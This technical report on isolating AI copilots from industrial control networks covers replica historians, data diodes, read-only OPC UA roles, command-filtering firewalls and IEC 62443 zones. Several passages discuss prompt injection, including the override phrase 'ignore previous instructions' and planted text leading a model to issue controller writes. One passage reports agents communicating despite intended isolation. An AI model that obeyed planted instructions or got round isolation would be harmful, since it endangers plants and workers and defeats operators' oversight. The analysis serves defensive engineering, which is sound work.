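Most of these figures are assumptions, but a few have some support. The 60 seconds is the longer polling interval in NIST's SCADA example. The 0.4 seconds comes from Purdue University's small research reactor, where encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took a mean of about 390 milliseconds (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*). The model's times come from Klymenko's tests of small language models on a single graphics card (2026, *Explaining Process,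 Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*). One short explanation took about half a second with a medium-sized model and 15 seconds with the largest.

In the slow arrangement, nearly half the delay comes from a polling interval that long predates the diode, and more than a third comes from the model. The link adds one second. A plant that finds its copilot too slow should probably check the polling interval and the model before the one-way hardware.

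Forecasts of equipment failure 30 days ahead could use data that is hours old. Investigations and shift reports can use data that is minutes old. The quick arrangement is fast enough for an operator's question about current conditions, and perhaps the slow one is as well, provided that the answer shows the time of the reading. Operators responding to an alarm need the control room's own screens. The Purdue researchers want their digital twin, a computer model that runs in step with the reactor, to stay within one second of it, and even the quick arrangement would be too slow for that. Their detailed simulations took 2 hours and 8.6 hours on a computing cluster, so they trained faster approximations to use during operation.

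### Gaps and backfill

Packets get lost, computers restart and links fail, so the replica will sometimes be missing data. On a two-way network, software on the replica's side can request the missing data from the source. AVEVA's *History recovery* describes an interface between two PI databases that finds the time of the replica's latest value for each tag, then retrieves everything since then from the source.

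A diode blocks the outside agent's requests for missing data, so the plant-side agent repeatedly resends recent history, and the outside agent compares each block with the replica and adds any missing values. OPSWAT's *Optimizing AVEVA Pi Historical Backfill* gives starting values of a 4-hour window, 60-minute blocks, and a limit of 5,000 values per second. Each resend leaves out the newest 30 minutes, because the historian may still discard some of those values. A reading lost at 03:10 would therefore stay missing from the replica until at least 03:40, even if the link recovered a second later.

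Whether the agent can keep up depends on how much data the plant stores. With the newest half hour left out, a 4-hour window covers 3.5 hours, or 12,600 seconds. For 10,000 tags that each store one value every ten seconds:

- 10,000 × 12,600 ÷ 10 = 12.6 million values per cycle
- 12.6 million ÷ 5,000 per second = 2,520 seconds, or 42 minutes

If the tags store a value every second, a cycle takes ten times as long, or 7 hours. This is longer than the window, so some data would leave the window before the agent reached them. OPSWAT calls this a history overrun. Raising the speed limit can send data faster than the outside agent can handle. That agent can queue up to 5,000 blocks, and if it falls behind, it discards all of them.

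If the link is down from 22:00 until 04:00, the first cycle after the repair covers midnight to 03:30, which includes the pump trip. Later cycles fill in the last half hour, but the two hours before midnight are outside the window. An engineer on the plant side has to notice the gap and start a separate backfill for it, or choose a longer window in advance. The product allows windows of up to 168 hours, but longer windows make the cycles longer.

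A silent link failure is harder to notice than a gap in the data, because the last value stays on the replica with its quality code still marked "good". That code describes the reading at the instrument, not the state of the link. The copilot's software should therefore compare the newest timestamp with the present time before it treats a value as current. OPSWAT's agents also publish statistics as tags, including overrun counts, which a tool server could check before it passes data to the model.

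Leaving such checks to the language model would be risky. Klymenko tested four models on 260 simulated incidents in which a reading was abnormal because the process had changed, an instrument had failed, or the data had been corrupted in transit. Conventional detection software identified the cause correctly in 90% of cases. The best model reached 59% when given the same evidence as the software but not the software's conclusion. For corrupted data, the software was right in all 100 cases and the models in 20 to 57, mostly because they attributed the problem to the instrument. These were small models that run on a plant's own computer, and the leading models might do much better. Klymenko proposes that ordinary software decide whether a value is missing or corrupt and that the model explain the decision in plain language. This approach would suit a replica even if the leading models did better.

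### Clocks and late corrections

The order of events often distinguishes between two explanations of a trip. A valve that closed ten seconds before pump P-101 stopped may have starved the pump, but if it closed ten seconds afterwards, it was probably an automatic response. If the valve and the pump belong to systems whose clocks differ by 20 seconds, the historian can record the events in the wrong order, and the replica will contain the same error.

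The replica's computer also needs the correct time to judge how old a value is and to interpret a question about "the last ten minutes". Computers normally set their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server. A diode prevents that exchange with a server inside the plant, so the outside network needs its own time source. GE Digital's *Data Recovery* also warns that recovery may be incomplete if the data collection program and the historian are in different time zones.

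The yearly change to summer time can also make backfill fail. OPSWAT reports that when clocks jump forward from 2:00 to 3:00, the skipped hour does not exist in the PI database, and any backfill query that starts or ends inside it fails without processing any data. If P-101 had tripped at 03:10 that night, an engineer might have had to repair the record by hand, choosing start and end times that avoid the missing hour.

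Plant staff sometimes correct old data, for example after they find a badly calibrated sensor. AVEVA Historian passes later insertions and updates on to the second server, along with readings that a remote device stored during an outage and delivered late. Owl's product also copies additions, changes and deletions. OPSWAT's backfill only finds corrections inside its window, and with deletion switched off, a value deleted from the original stays on the copy. Because corrections can change the copied data, a copilot can give different answers to the same question on different days without any fault in the model. If someone is going to act on an answer, storing the rows it was based on helps.

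### Names, alarms and other missing context

Someone who has worked at the plant for years recognises `P101.AMPS`, but an AI model needs a description that connects the tag to a pump, the pump to the furnace, and the number to a unit. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) measured how much such descriptions help. AI agents received data from simulated mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball, and had to identify which physical property, if any, had changed during the run. With noisy data and direct answers, GPT-5.5 was right 83% of the time when it had a description of the system and the names of the measurements and possible causes, and 51% of the time without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56% to 31%. The size of the effect may differ in a refinery, which is far more complicated, but a plant that exports only tag names and numbers leaves out the kind of information that helped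 both models.

The Purdue researchers store each signal's name, unit, sampling rate and subsystem with its values. Their language-model assistant can also search operators' logs, technical specifications and operating procedures. Commercial tools vary more in the data they provide. AVEVA's *AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026) shows a planned MCP server for AVEVA Historian that will first provide values, times and quality codes, and later add alarms, events and asset types.

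Replication can also change tag names and number types. OPSWAT's connector can add a prefix of up to 20 characters to every tag, so `P101.AMPS` may become `SITE2_P101.AMPS` on the copy. This helps when several plants feed one replica, since two of them may have a pump P-101. Logic Control's *Tech Note 884 Setting up Tiered Historians* warns that one system lets users create a replicated tag with a name that already exists on the second server. AVEVA notes that, in some configurations, a whole-number tag becomes a decimal tag when its data move to a PI server.

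Some copies contain only summaries, which save space but can hide a short event. In the pump example, the suction pressure was 0.6 bar for 70 seconds and 2.1 bar for the rest of the hour. The hourly average is (0.6 × 70 + 2.1 × 3,530) ÷ 3,600, or about 2.07 bar. A copilot that sees only this average would find nothing unusual and might look for an electrical fault.

The alarm log would be the most useful missing item for this question, since one line might name the protection that stopped the pump. Alarms often take a separate route from measurements. AVEVA lists them as unsupported by its OPC UA server for the PI System, and GE Digital's *Configure the Server-to-Server Distributor* describes a separate setting that turns alarm replication on or off. OPSWAT's diode can carry alarms from servers that use OPC Classic, the older version of the protocol. Before connecting a copilot, plant staff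 could check whether someone can explain a few past trips from the replica alone.

### Where to put the replica

A plant can place the replica in a demilitarized zone between two firewalls, behind a data diode, or in the cloud.

In the DMZ arrangement, the plant-side firewall lets the plant's historian exchange data with the replica, and the office-side firewall lets the copilot query the replica. Gaps in the replica's data are easy to repair because the two databases can communicate both ways. A write normally stops at the replica, but a historian can sometimes send values back to the system that supplied them. Mazutti (2025), in *Add the feature to create writing tags via OPC UA*, a request to AVEVA, points out that an older adapter already lets a suitably configured tag do this. When meierke1 (2022) asked for a similar feature in a newer connector, in *Allow sending data to the OPC UA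 Server*, AVEVA declined, citing the integrity and security of its customers' operations. Another user objected in 2025 that programs that tune controllers automatically need to write values back. Anyone who relies on a DMZ replica to keep a copilot read-only should check that no such tag exists. The firewall's own rules can also fail.

With a diode, a forgotten setting of this kind is harmless because a value that leaves the replica cannot reach the plant. However, the diode makes backfill more laborious, as described above, and plant staff have to log in on their own side to change which tags are selected.

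A cloud copy suits a company that wants to compare many plants. Engineering Update's *Secure Data Access For Industrial AI* describes a version built on Cogent DataHub. The software opens a connection from the plant to a DMZ, copies the data there, and forwards them to a cloud AI service over MQTT, a protocol in which senders publish messages to a central broker that distributes them to subscribers. The plant's firewall accepts no incoming connections, but replies can travel back over the connection the plant opened, and DataHub has an option for two-way data flow. MQTT can also carry commands if software in the plant subscribes to them. DataHub supports adding a diode between the plant and the DMZ, which would block traffic back into the plant. Gathering so much operating data in one place also creates a risk, since CISA warns that attackers could use the data to plan more precisely targeted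 damage.

| Placement | How gaps get filled | Where a write can end up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMZ between two firewalls | The copy's software requests missing data | The replica, or the plant if settings and firewall rules allow it | Protection depends on correct configuration |
| Behind a data diode | The plant resends recent history without a request | The replica only | Long outages may need repair by hand |
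| Cloud, fed by outbound messages | Depends on what the sending software stores and resends | The cloud copy, or the plant if software there accepts messages back | Operating data leave the company's premises |

AVEVA plans to offer MCP connections for systems both on customers' own premises and in the cloud, according to IT News Africa's *AVEVA Announces New Capabilities to Embed AI across Industrial Organizations* (2026).

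### When the tool can ask only for exported data

A copilot connected to the control network could collect more data to check its own answer. To test a diagnosis of a blocked strainer, for example, it could read the pressure drop across the strainer from the controller, or request readings every tenth of a second. A copilot behind a diode can get those readings only if the plant already exports them. Otherwise it can only name the missing measurement, and a person has to look it up in the control room or add it to the export. After staff add a tag, OPSWAT's replica may take up to two hours to list it, and the tag's older values may need a separate backfill.

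Staff could avoid most such requests by exporting nearly everything, and the link has enough bandwidth to do this for ordinary sensor readings. The more likely limits are the number of tags the replica's licence covers, the speed of backfill, and how much the company wants to reveal about its process. Starting with past incidents gives a more useful selection of tags than starting with the control-room screens, because the measurement that explains a failure may be one that nobody routinely watches.

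The restriction also protects the plant's computers from heavy use by an AI tool. The three strongest agents in the *TraceBench* experiments printed an average of more than 4,600 numbers per session as they tried one analysis after another. On a live historian or an old controller, repeated analysis like this could slow down software that operators depend on. On a replica, a badly written query that runs for an hour affects only the other users of the copy. This is a practical reason to use a push-based architecture, in which the plant sends data out and outside systems cannot reach in to fetch them. GovWin IQ's *CISA's Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT Points the Way* includes this design in its summary of the official advice.

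## How one-way hardware compares with read-only accounts and firewalls

A replica historian keeps an AI tool away from the plant's own database, but the plant still needs a barrier to stop writes from travelling past the replica to the control network. The table lists the five main barriers from weakest to strongest, assuming each is set up properly.

| Barrier | What must fail before a write gets through | Who can change it | How an auditor checks it |
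|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model outputs a write call, by mistake or because of planted text | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Attack the model many times and count the failures |
| Tool list without write functions | A tool can do more than its name suggests, or an intruder takes over the tool server | The tool server's developer or supplier | List the tools and read their code |
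| Read-only account or OPC UA role | The server grants too much, or the tool obtains another account | The server's security administrator | Log in as the tool and list everything it can write to |
| Firewall that filters industrial commands | A rule is wrong, the firewall has a flaw, or an intruder has an administrator's password | Network administrators, often remotely | Compare the rules with the policy and send test writes |
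| Data diode | Somebody connects a return fibre or another cable | Someone standing at the equipment | Trace the fibres and cables |

The ranking depends mostly on how far each barrier is from the AI tool. An intruder on the copilot's computer has already passed the first two barriers. The plant's server still enforces the account's limits, and the firewall blocks a write even if the intruder has stolen an engineer's password.

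### Instructions and tool lists

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database executes them. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions. Training can make attacks harder, but filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" do little because an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly.

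An auditor can therefore only estimate how often an instruction fails. Even if none of 200 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and the result is out of date once the model is updated.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model has, which makes the tool list much more important than the prompt. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, the demonstrator that changed a motor's speed gave the model read, write and adjust tools. Without the write and adjust tools, a call to "write" would return an error. But the prompt also contained the machines' login details, so if the model also had a general tool, such as one that runs Python scripts, it could use those details to write to the controller.

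Tool names can also mislead an auditor. OPC UA servers offer variables that a client can read and write, and methods, which are functions it can call. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains how a machine's skills can become methods that a model can call through MCP tools. A tool called "start cycle" sets a machine in motion without writing a value to any variable.

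Some copilots can write to the controller, but only with a person's approval. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant that writes programs for a Mitsubishi controller. It has four levels of access: giving advice, displaying code, compiling the code when the engineer asks, and loading it onto the controller once the engineer confirms. This is far better than letting the model load code on its own. But the assistant still has a path to the controller, and an engineer who has approved forty good programs may not read the next one very closely.

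### Accounts and roles

OPC UA has standard roles that determine what a connected program may do. According to the OPC Foundation, an Observer may read live and historical data, and an Operator may also write some live values and call some methods. A copilot should normally have the Observer role.

The server adds up the permissions of all the roles an account holds, so an Operator account that is also made an Observer can still write. The Supervisor role could be mistaken for read-only because its suggested permissions don't include writing live data, but they do include calling methods.

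A server can also tie a role to a particular program. In one of the OPC Foundation's examples, a user named Joe can write to a set point from the operator station's software, but not from a generic OPC UA program. A copilot that obtained Joe's password still couldn't change the set point, because it couldn't present the operator station's certificate.

However, the OPC Foundation's *Roles* says servers may implement all, part or none of this scheme. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) surveyed the OPC UA servers reachable from the internet and found that 44% let anyone read and write data and execute functions. About 92% had at least one configuration deficit. Those figures are six years old and cover only exposed servers, so a typical plant may do better, but they are a good reason to test an account before relying on it.

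Testing whether a copilot's account is read-only is fairly simple. *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* (2020) describes an extension to Metasploit, a widely used security testing program, that logs in to a server and finds which variables the account can read or write. If an auditor runs it with the copilot's credentials, the list of writable variables should be empty. The test needs repeating because an administrator can change the permissions later.

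### Firewalls that inspect commands

A basic firewall filters traffic by address and port, so it can't allow Modbus reads while blocking writes, because both use the same port. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published with seven partner agencies in 2026, recommends deep packet inspection where the difference between reading and writing matters. With deep packet inspection, the firewall checks the command inside each packet.

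A firewall rule should list the commands it allows rather than the ones it blocks. A firewall that drops Modbus codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 blocks the usual write commands, but codes 22 and 23 can also change registers. A rule that allows only codes 1 to 4 blocks all of these, along with any code the administrator doesn't know about.

Encryption protects commands from tampering in transit, but it also hides them from the firewall. To inspect encrypted traffic, the firewall has to decrypt it, and NCSC warns that an intruder who takes over such a device can undermine the communications it was meant to protect.

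A remote intruder may be able to edit a firewall rule, but a data diode has no rules to edit, and creating a return path would require someone on site to plug in a fibre. An auditor's inspection of a diode also stays valid until someone touches the equipment, whereas a firewall review is out of date after the next rule change.

### What several software barriers add up to

Most plants use more than one barrier. Suppose that a model obeys a planted instruction one time in 20. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 50 chance that the copilot's account can write when it shouldn't, and a 1 in 50 chance that the firewall has a rule that lets the write through. If these are independent, the chance that a single attack succeeds is:

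- 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000

These numbers are invented, and the result is too optimistic for two reasons. The first is that the attacker can try again. After 60 attempts, there is a 95% chance that the model has obeyed the attacker at least once, but repeated attempts don't change whether a firewall rule is wrong. The attacker's overall chance of success is then close to 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500, so the instruction adds almost no protection.

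The other reason is that the account and the firewall may fail together. If one contractor set up both and wrongly believed that the copilot needed write access, the chance that both fail is closer to 1 in 50. Having a different person check each barrier is an easy way to avoid this.

### Why "outbound only" still lets traffic in

Many firewalls at plant boundaries have a rule that allows only outbound connections. This sounds like a data diode in software, but the rule restricts who can start a connection, and once a connection exists, data can flow both ways. NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009) explains this with an example:

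1. A computer inside, at address 192.168.1.100, asks to connect to port 80 of a computer outside, at 192.0.2.71. The rules allow it, so the firewall adds a line to its state table with both addresses, both ports and the status "initiated".
2. The outside computer replies. The reply matches the line in the table, so the firewall lets it in.
3. Once the two computers have finished the opening exchange, the status changes to "established". All further traffic that matches the line can pass until the connection ends.

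No administrator has to write a rule for the replies, and TCP wouldn't work without them.

A reply can contain anything that the software inside the plant will accept. Suppose a program in the plant sends furnace readings to a cloud service every minute and requests any new settings. The service returns "set point: 375". The firewall lets this through because it is an ordinary reply on an approved connection. If the program passes the number on to the controller, the outbound-only link has delivered a command. Even if the program is designed to receive only an acknowledgement, an intruder could send a reply that exploits a flaw in the program and take control of the computer it runs on.

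The rule is still worth having. NCSC recommends that every connection start from inside the plant, because outsiders then have no open port to find and attack. But the rule helps much less against the computer at the other end of an approved connection, and with an AI tool, that is the computer plant operators are worried about.

An administrator can make a firewall behave more like a diode by sending the data over UDP and dropping every packet headed towards the plant. NCSC describes UDP with network rules as the simplest form of one-way flow. The drop rule has to be explicit, because most firewalls that track connections admit UDP replies until a timer runs out. This setup has the same trouble with lost packets as a diode, and a single change to the firewall rules can reopen the path.

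In its 2023 guide for plants, NIST says companies vary considerably in how strictly they control outbound traffic, and suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

### Misconfigured rules and unpatched devices

Reliable figures on how often plant firewalls are misconfigured are hard to find. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, lists misconfiguration among the weaknesses of firewalls but gives no rate. The OPC UA survey is perhaps the closest measurement, but it covers servers rather than firewalls. The argument that firewall rules decay is therefore based mostly on experience. For example, a technician opens a port for a contractor's visit and nobody closes it. NIST recommends formal change control, with periodic reviews and tests of firewall rules.

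The evidence on flaws in the devices themselves is much better. The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report analysing thousands of security breaches. In the 2025 edition, VPN devices (which let people connect from outside) and other equipment at the network's edge made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited software flaws, up from 3% a year earlier. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that owners had fully fixed barely half of the flaws in such equipment, and the median fix took 32 days.

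The 2026 edition is worse. Software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches and overtook stolen passwords for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for network equipment, compares other figures from the two editions:

| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
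| Breaches involving VPNs, firewalls, routers or switches | 1.5% | 5% |
| Flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities that owners fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Part of the rise from 1.5% to 5% comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote access cases. Eclypsium also quotes Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, who said half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank addressed in the past year were on perimeter devices.

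Suppose a plant's firewall has two serious flaws a year and staff take the median 43 days to fix each. If the two periods don't overlap, the firewall has a known hole for 86 days, or almost a quarter of the year.

This probably overstates the danger to a firewall deep inside a company. Verizon's figures cover all industries, and anyone can attack a device on the internet, while only machines that can already reach the firewall in front of a control network can attack it. But plants may be slower than average to install patches. NIST notes that some run almost continuously and have only short maintenance windows. The optics of a diode need no security patches, though the proxies on either side do.

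### Whether capable AI agents strengthen the case for hardware

A firewall that would hold off a human intruder for months may not hold off an AI agent that can test thousands of variations overnight. Verizon says that AI has shortened attacks from months to hours. Eclypsium reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox during tests with Mozilla, the browser's maker. There is also evidence that isolation between AI agents can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated.

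Not all of this evidence favours diodes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition happened between November 2024 and October 2025. That was before the recent surge in flaws found by AI, so slow patching explains the poor figures better than capable AI agents do. Defenders also have these AI models. Microsoft fixed more than 500 vulnerabilities in the first five months of 2026 and credits AI-assisted analysis for part of the increase.

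However, a fix only helps once someone installs it. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to patch than a year earlier. Faster discovery could make firewalls safer for a company that patches within days, but it gives a plant that waits for its yearly shutdown to patch a longer list of published flaws that attackers can use in the meantime.

The tools an agent can run matter at least as much as how capable it is. A copilot with three fixed read tools can only output the names of those tools and their inputs, so it can't send the firewall a packet of its own design, however capable the model is. An agent with a command line on a networked computer can scan the firewall, look up its known flaws and write code to exploit them. If an assistant only answers questions, removing the command line eliminates much of this risk with little downside.

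Many analysis agents need to write and run their own code. The argument for hardware is strong for these agents because the plant can't predict what they will try, and a diode protects its link equally well however good they become. Other routes into the plant may remain, including the people who read the agent's advice. For a narrow copilot at a plant that patches promptly, AI progress alone is a fairly weak reason to buy a diode.

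### The case for a well-guarded two-way link

NIST describes firewalls as very flexible and says that they are typically the main protection for OT devices. Flexibility is valuable because attacks change while plant equipment mostly stays the same. When a new attack appears, an administrator can add a firewall rule the same day. NCSC advises companies to invest in boundary devices that are easy to patch, reconfigure and replace, since this work can be done without disturbing the controllers behind them.

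A two-way link also lets a supplier's engineer examine a failing compressor remotely at any hour. Following NCSC's advice, the engineer might log in to a gateway in the DMZ, using a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't steal. Plant staff would switch on access for this job, and the gateway would relay the connection only to the compressor's controller and record the session. Staff would switch the access off when the work was done. The same arrangement can deliver patches. A plant whose only link is an outbound diode has to find another way to do both, often by sending a person.

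Monitoring works better in a plant than in an office because plant traffic is more repetitive. A copilot with read-only access should never send a write command, so a single attempt justifies an alarm. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An alarm about a changed set point may arrive after the valve has moved, and NCSC cautions that such detection shouldn't replace the controls that block unwanted commands.

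Scott wrote in 2015 that in many cases the disadvantages of diodes "far outweigh the pros". They broke most protocols, few people knew how to install them, and most control system makers had not approved them. Protocols are much less of a problem now that gateways can copy historians and OPC UA servers. It is still easier to hire someone who understands firewalls than someone who understands diodes.

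A bottling line is a good candidate for a two-way link. If guards and emergency stops protect the workers, a wrong command may at worst ruin a shift's output. The supplier might log in every month to fix faults. A replica in a DMZ, a tested read-only account and a firewall that allows only read commands would be reasonable protection for the line's copilot, and the money for a diode might be better spent elsewhere. At the refinery furnace, a wrong command could contribute to a fire or a long shutdown, and even a 1 in 2,500 chance may be too high.

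All of this depends on someone reviewing the link's rules, installing patches and answering alarms. The small plants where the possible harm is lowest often have nobody to do this work. If such a plant only sends data out and never needs remote support, a diode may suit it better than a firewall that nobody maintains.

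## Placing AI tools in zones and conduits under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops with the International Society of Automation (ISA). It gives a company that owns both a bottling line and a refinery a consistent way to decide how much protection each one gets. Part 3-2 explains how to assess a plant's risks and divide the plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets that share security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones that share security requirements. Part 3-3 lists technical requirements for the control system.

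Every asset has to belong to a zone, including an AI copilot. In its edition of Part 3-2, ISA (2020) warns that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because threats, weaknesses and the owner's tolerance for risk differ from plant to plant. The standard therefore has no ready-made diagram showing where an AI tool belongs, and the company has to work that out in seven steps.

### The seven steps of Part 3-2

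For example, a chemical plant might have a reactor that gives off a lot of heat. If the cooling fails, or someone sends the controller a wrong set point, the reaction can run away and release toxic gas. A safety instrumented system can stop the reaction. The company wants a copilot that uses a language model in the cloud to answer engineers' questions about past batches.

1. Define the system. Staff list the equipment they are assessing, draw its perimeter and mark every access point, including the modem that a supplier installed years ago.
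2. Make a first risk assessment. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group within ISA, explains that this assessment assumes a likelihood of one. Nobody argues yet about whether an attacker could get in. They only ask what the worst result would be.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits. Business computers go into different zones from the control system. Safety equipment gets its own zone, and if that is impossible, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. The standard also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, for laptops and USB devices that staff connect temporarily, and for devices that connect through external networks.
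4. Compare the worst case with the risk the company tolerates. If it is tolerable, staff can go straight to step 6. A toxic release never will be.
5. Assess each zone and conduit in detail. Staff list threats and weaknesses, estimate consequences and likelihood without any countermeasures, and set a target security level. They then take account of the existing countermeasures. If the remaining risk is still too high, the company adds more countermeasures, transfers the risk or accepts it.
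6. Document the result. This includes drawings of all zones and conduits, assumptions about the surroundings, the tolerable risk and any legal requirements.
7. Obtain the owner's approval. The specialists who carry out the assessment usually have no authority to accept a risk, so the managers responsible for the process have to review and approve it.

Two companies can follow these steps correctly at identical plants and end up with different networks, because the standard lets each company set its own risk scales and tolerable risk. A company that wants a cheap design can probably find numbers to justify it, though step 7 at least makes a particular manager answerable for them. The assessment also goes out of date. For example, if a supplier's update gives the copilot a tool that can write, step 5 needs repeating even if the network hasn't changed.

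### Target, capability and achieved levels

IEC security levels (SLs) describe the attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand. SL 1 covers accidents and casual misuse. SL 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, general skills and few resources. SL 3 covers attackers who use sophisticated methods, know industrial control systems and have moderate resources. SL 4 covers attackers with the same methods and knowledge but extensive resources and strong motivation. *IEC 62443*, by the consultancy SEQRED, counts 37 requirements at SL 1 and another 23 at SL 2.

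AI complicates these definitions because they depend on an attacker's skills. The attackers in the NSA's advisory on Siemens controllers used AI to write scripts that used to require someone familiar with the protocol. A company that chose SL 2 because it assumed few people could write such scripts should probably reconsider.

The standard uses the same scale for three different things:

- The target level (SL-T) is the level that the risk assessment calls for in a particular zone or conduit.
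- The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product or system can provide when staff configure it properly.
- The achieved level (SL-A) is the level the installed system actually provides.

Suppose a zone has a target of SL 3, and the company buys a data diode with an SL 3 capability. Such diodes are on the market, according to *Role of Data Diodes in the Evolving Landscape of OT Cybersecurity* (Ahmed, 2023). If a technician leaves an ordinary cable bypassing the diode, the zone's achieved level may be no better than SL 1, even though the company bought a suitable diode with a genuine certificate.

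A product's certificate may also leave out the boundary. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for supervisory software, marks the requirements for zone boundary protection as "not applicable". This is legitimate, since those requirements are for network devices, but a buyer who sees "IEC 62443" on a copilot's data sheet still has to find out what protects the boundary. Determining the achieved security level requires inspecting the plant itself. ISA Security Compliance Institute's *ACSSA-100* describes an inspection scheme and a certification scheme that evaluate a control system as the owner has deployed it.

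A level can be a single number or a set of seven, one for each of the standard's foundational requirements: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. The chemical company might accept SL 1 from its cloud AI supplier for six of these but ask for SL 2 for data confidentiality, because the exported data reveal its recipes. In the order above, the target would be {1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1}.

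### What "restricted data flow" requires

The fifth foundational requirement, restricted data flow, matters most in deciding where a copilot can be placed. Part 3-3 divides it into system requirements (SR) and adds enhancements at higher security levels. Each applies at the level shown and above.

| Requirement | Applies from | What the control system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| SR 5.1, network segmentation | SL 1 | Separate control networks from other networks logically, for example with virtual networks on shared switches |
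| SR 5.1, enhancement 1 | SL 2 | Separate them physically, and separate critical control networks from non-critical ones |
| SR 5.1, enhancement 2 | SL 3 | Provide network services to the control networks without a connection to other networks |
| SR 5.1, enhancement 3 | SL 4 | Isolate critical control networks from non-critical ones, both logically and physically |
| SR 5.2, zone boundary protection | SL 1 | Monitor and control communication at zone boundaries |
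| SR 5.2, enhancement 1 | SL 2 | Deny all traffic by default and allow it only by exception |
| SR 5.2, enhancement 2 | SL 3 | Cut itself off from all outside communication ("island mode") |
| SR 5.2, enhancement 3 | SL 3 | Block all traffic across the boundary when the protection there fails ("fail close") |

Island mode lets staff disconnect the plant during an attack and keep producing, which limits how much the plant may depend on an AI tool outside the boundary. If operators can't run the reactor without that tool, they can't keep producing once the plant is disconnected.

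The fail close enhancement requires a firewall to block traffic if it crashes or loses power, whereas some network devices pass traffic straight through in that state so that business can continue. Blocking the traffic must not interfere with the safety system.

SR 5.3 restricts e-mail, social media and similar messages between people. From SL 1, the control system must be able to block such messages from outside, and from SL 3 it must also be able to block outgoing ones. Many office copilots read their users' e-mail. A copilot that did this inside a control zone would bring in text from e-mails that are not allowed there, and an attacker could have planted instructions in that text.

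### A diode is an option at every level

IEC 62443 does not require data diodes or other one-way hardware at any security level. The guidance for SR 5.2 lists unidirectional gateways among several suitable devices, along with proxies, routers, firewalls, guards and encrypted tunnels. SR 7.1, which covers attacks that flood a network with traffic, mentions outbound-only flow as one possible defence.

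Ahmed argues that SL 4 comes close to requiring a data diode. Enhancement 3 of SR 5.1 calls for physical isolation, which in his view diodes can provide but firewalls and DMZs cannot. His argument about firewalls is reasonable, because a firewall joins two networks with cables that carry signals both ways. But a strict reader could object that a diode also physically connects the networks, and that only a complete gap isolates them.

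More importantly, that enhancement concerns the boundary between critical and non-critical control networks, which at the chemical plant would be the boundary around the safety system. The link to the office, where the copilot gets its data, is a different boundary, so the enhancement doesn't support a salesperson's claim that SL 4 requires a diode there.

A diode makes several of the requirements easy to meet. It denies all inbound traffic, staff can isolate the zone as an island by unplugging one fibre, and it carries nothing when it has no power. Correctly configured firewalls can meet the same requirements, so the decision to buy a diode has to be based on the risk assessment.

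### The chemical plant with its copilot in the business zone

Here is one way to divide the plant.

| Zone | Contents | Target | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety instrumented system and its own engineering station | SL 3 | Last protection against a toxic release |
| Control | Reactor controllers | SL 2 | A wrong command could ruin a batch or force a shutdown |
| Supervisory | Operators' screens, engineering workstation, historian | SL 2 | Its computers can command the controllers |
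| DMZ | Replica historian | SL 2 | It lies between the plant and the office |
| Business | Office computers, the copilot and its tool server | SL 1 | It has no direct connection to the control system |
| Cloud AI | Language model run by a supplier | SL 1, with SL 2 for confidentiality | It receives questions and plant data |

The replica's position is conventional. Cisco (2022) reproduces an example network from Part 3-3 that has a "data historian mirror" in a DMZ between the industrial and enterprise networks.

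Five conduits connect the zones. The plant's suppliers do their maintenance in person, so there is no conduit for remote support.

| Conduit | What it carries | Direction of the data | Can anything travel back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to control | Temperatures and shutdown status | One way | No, the signals use one-way wiring |
| Control and supervisory | Readings up, set points down | Both ways | Yes, by design |
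| Supervisory to DMZ | Values for the replica | One way | Yes, replies and backfill requests pass the firewall |
| DMZ and business | The copilot's queries and the resulting rows | Both ways | Yes, by design |
| Business and cloud AI | Questions and rows out, tool calls and answers back | Both ways | Yes, by design |

The drawing would probably show the third conduit as a one-headed arrow, like the first, so an auditor has to ask separately what can come back.

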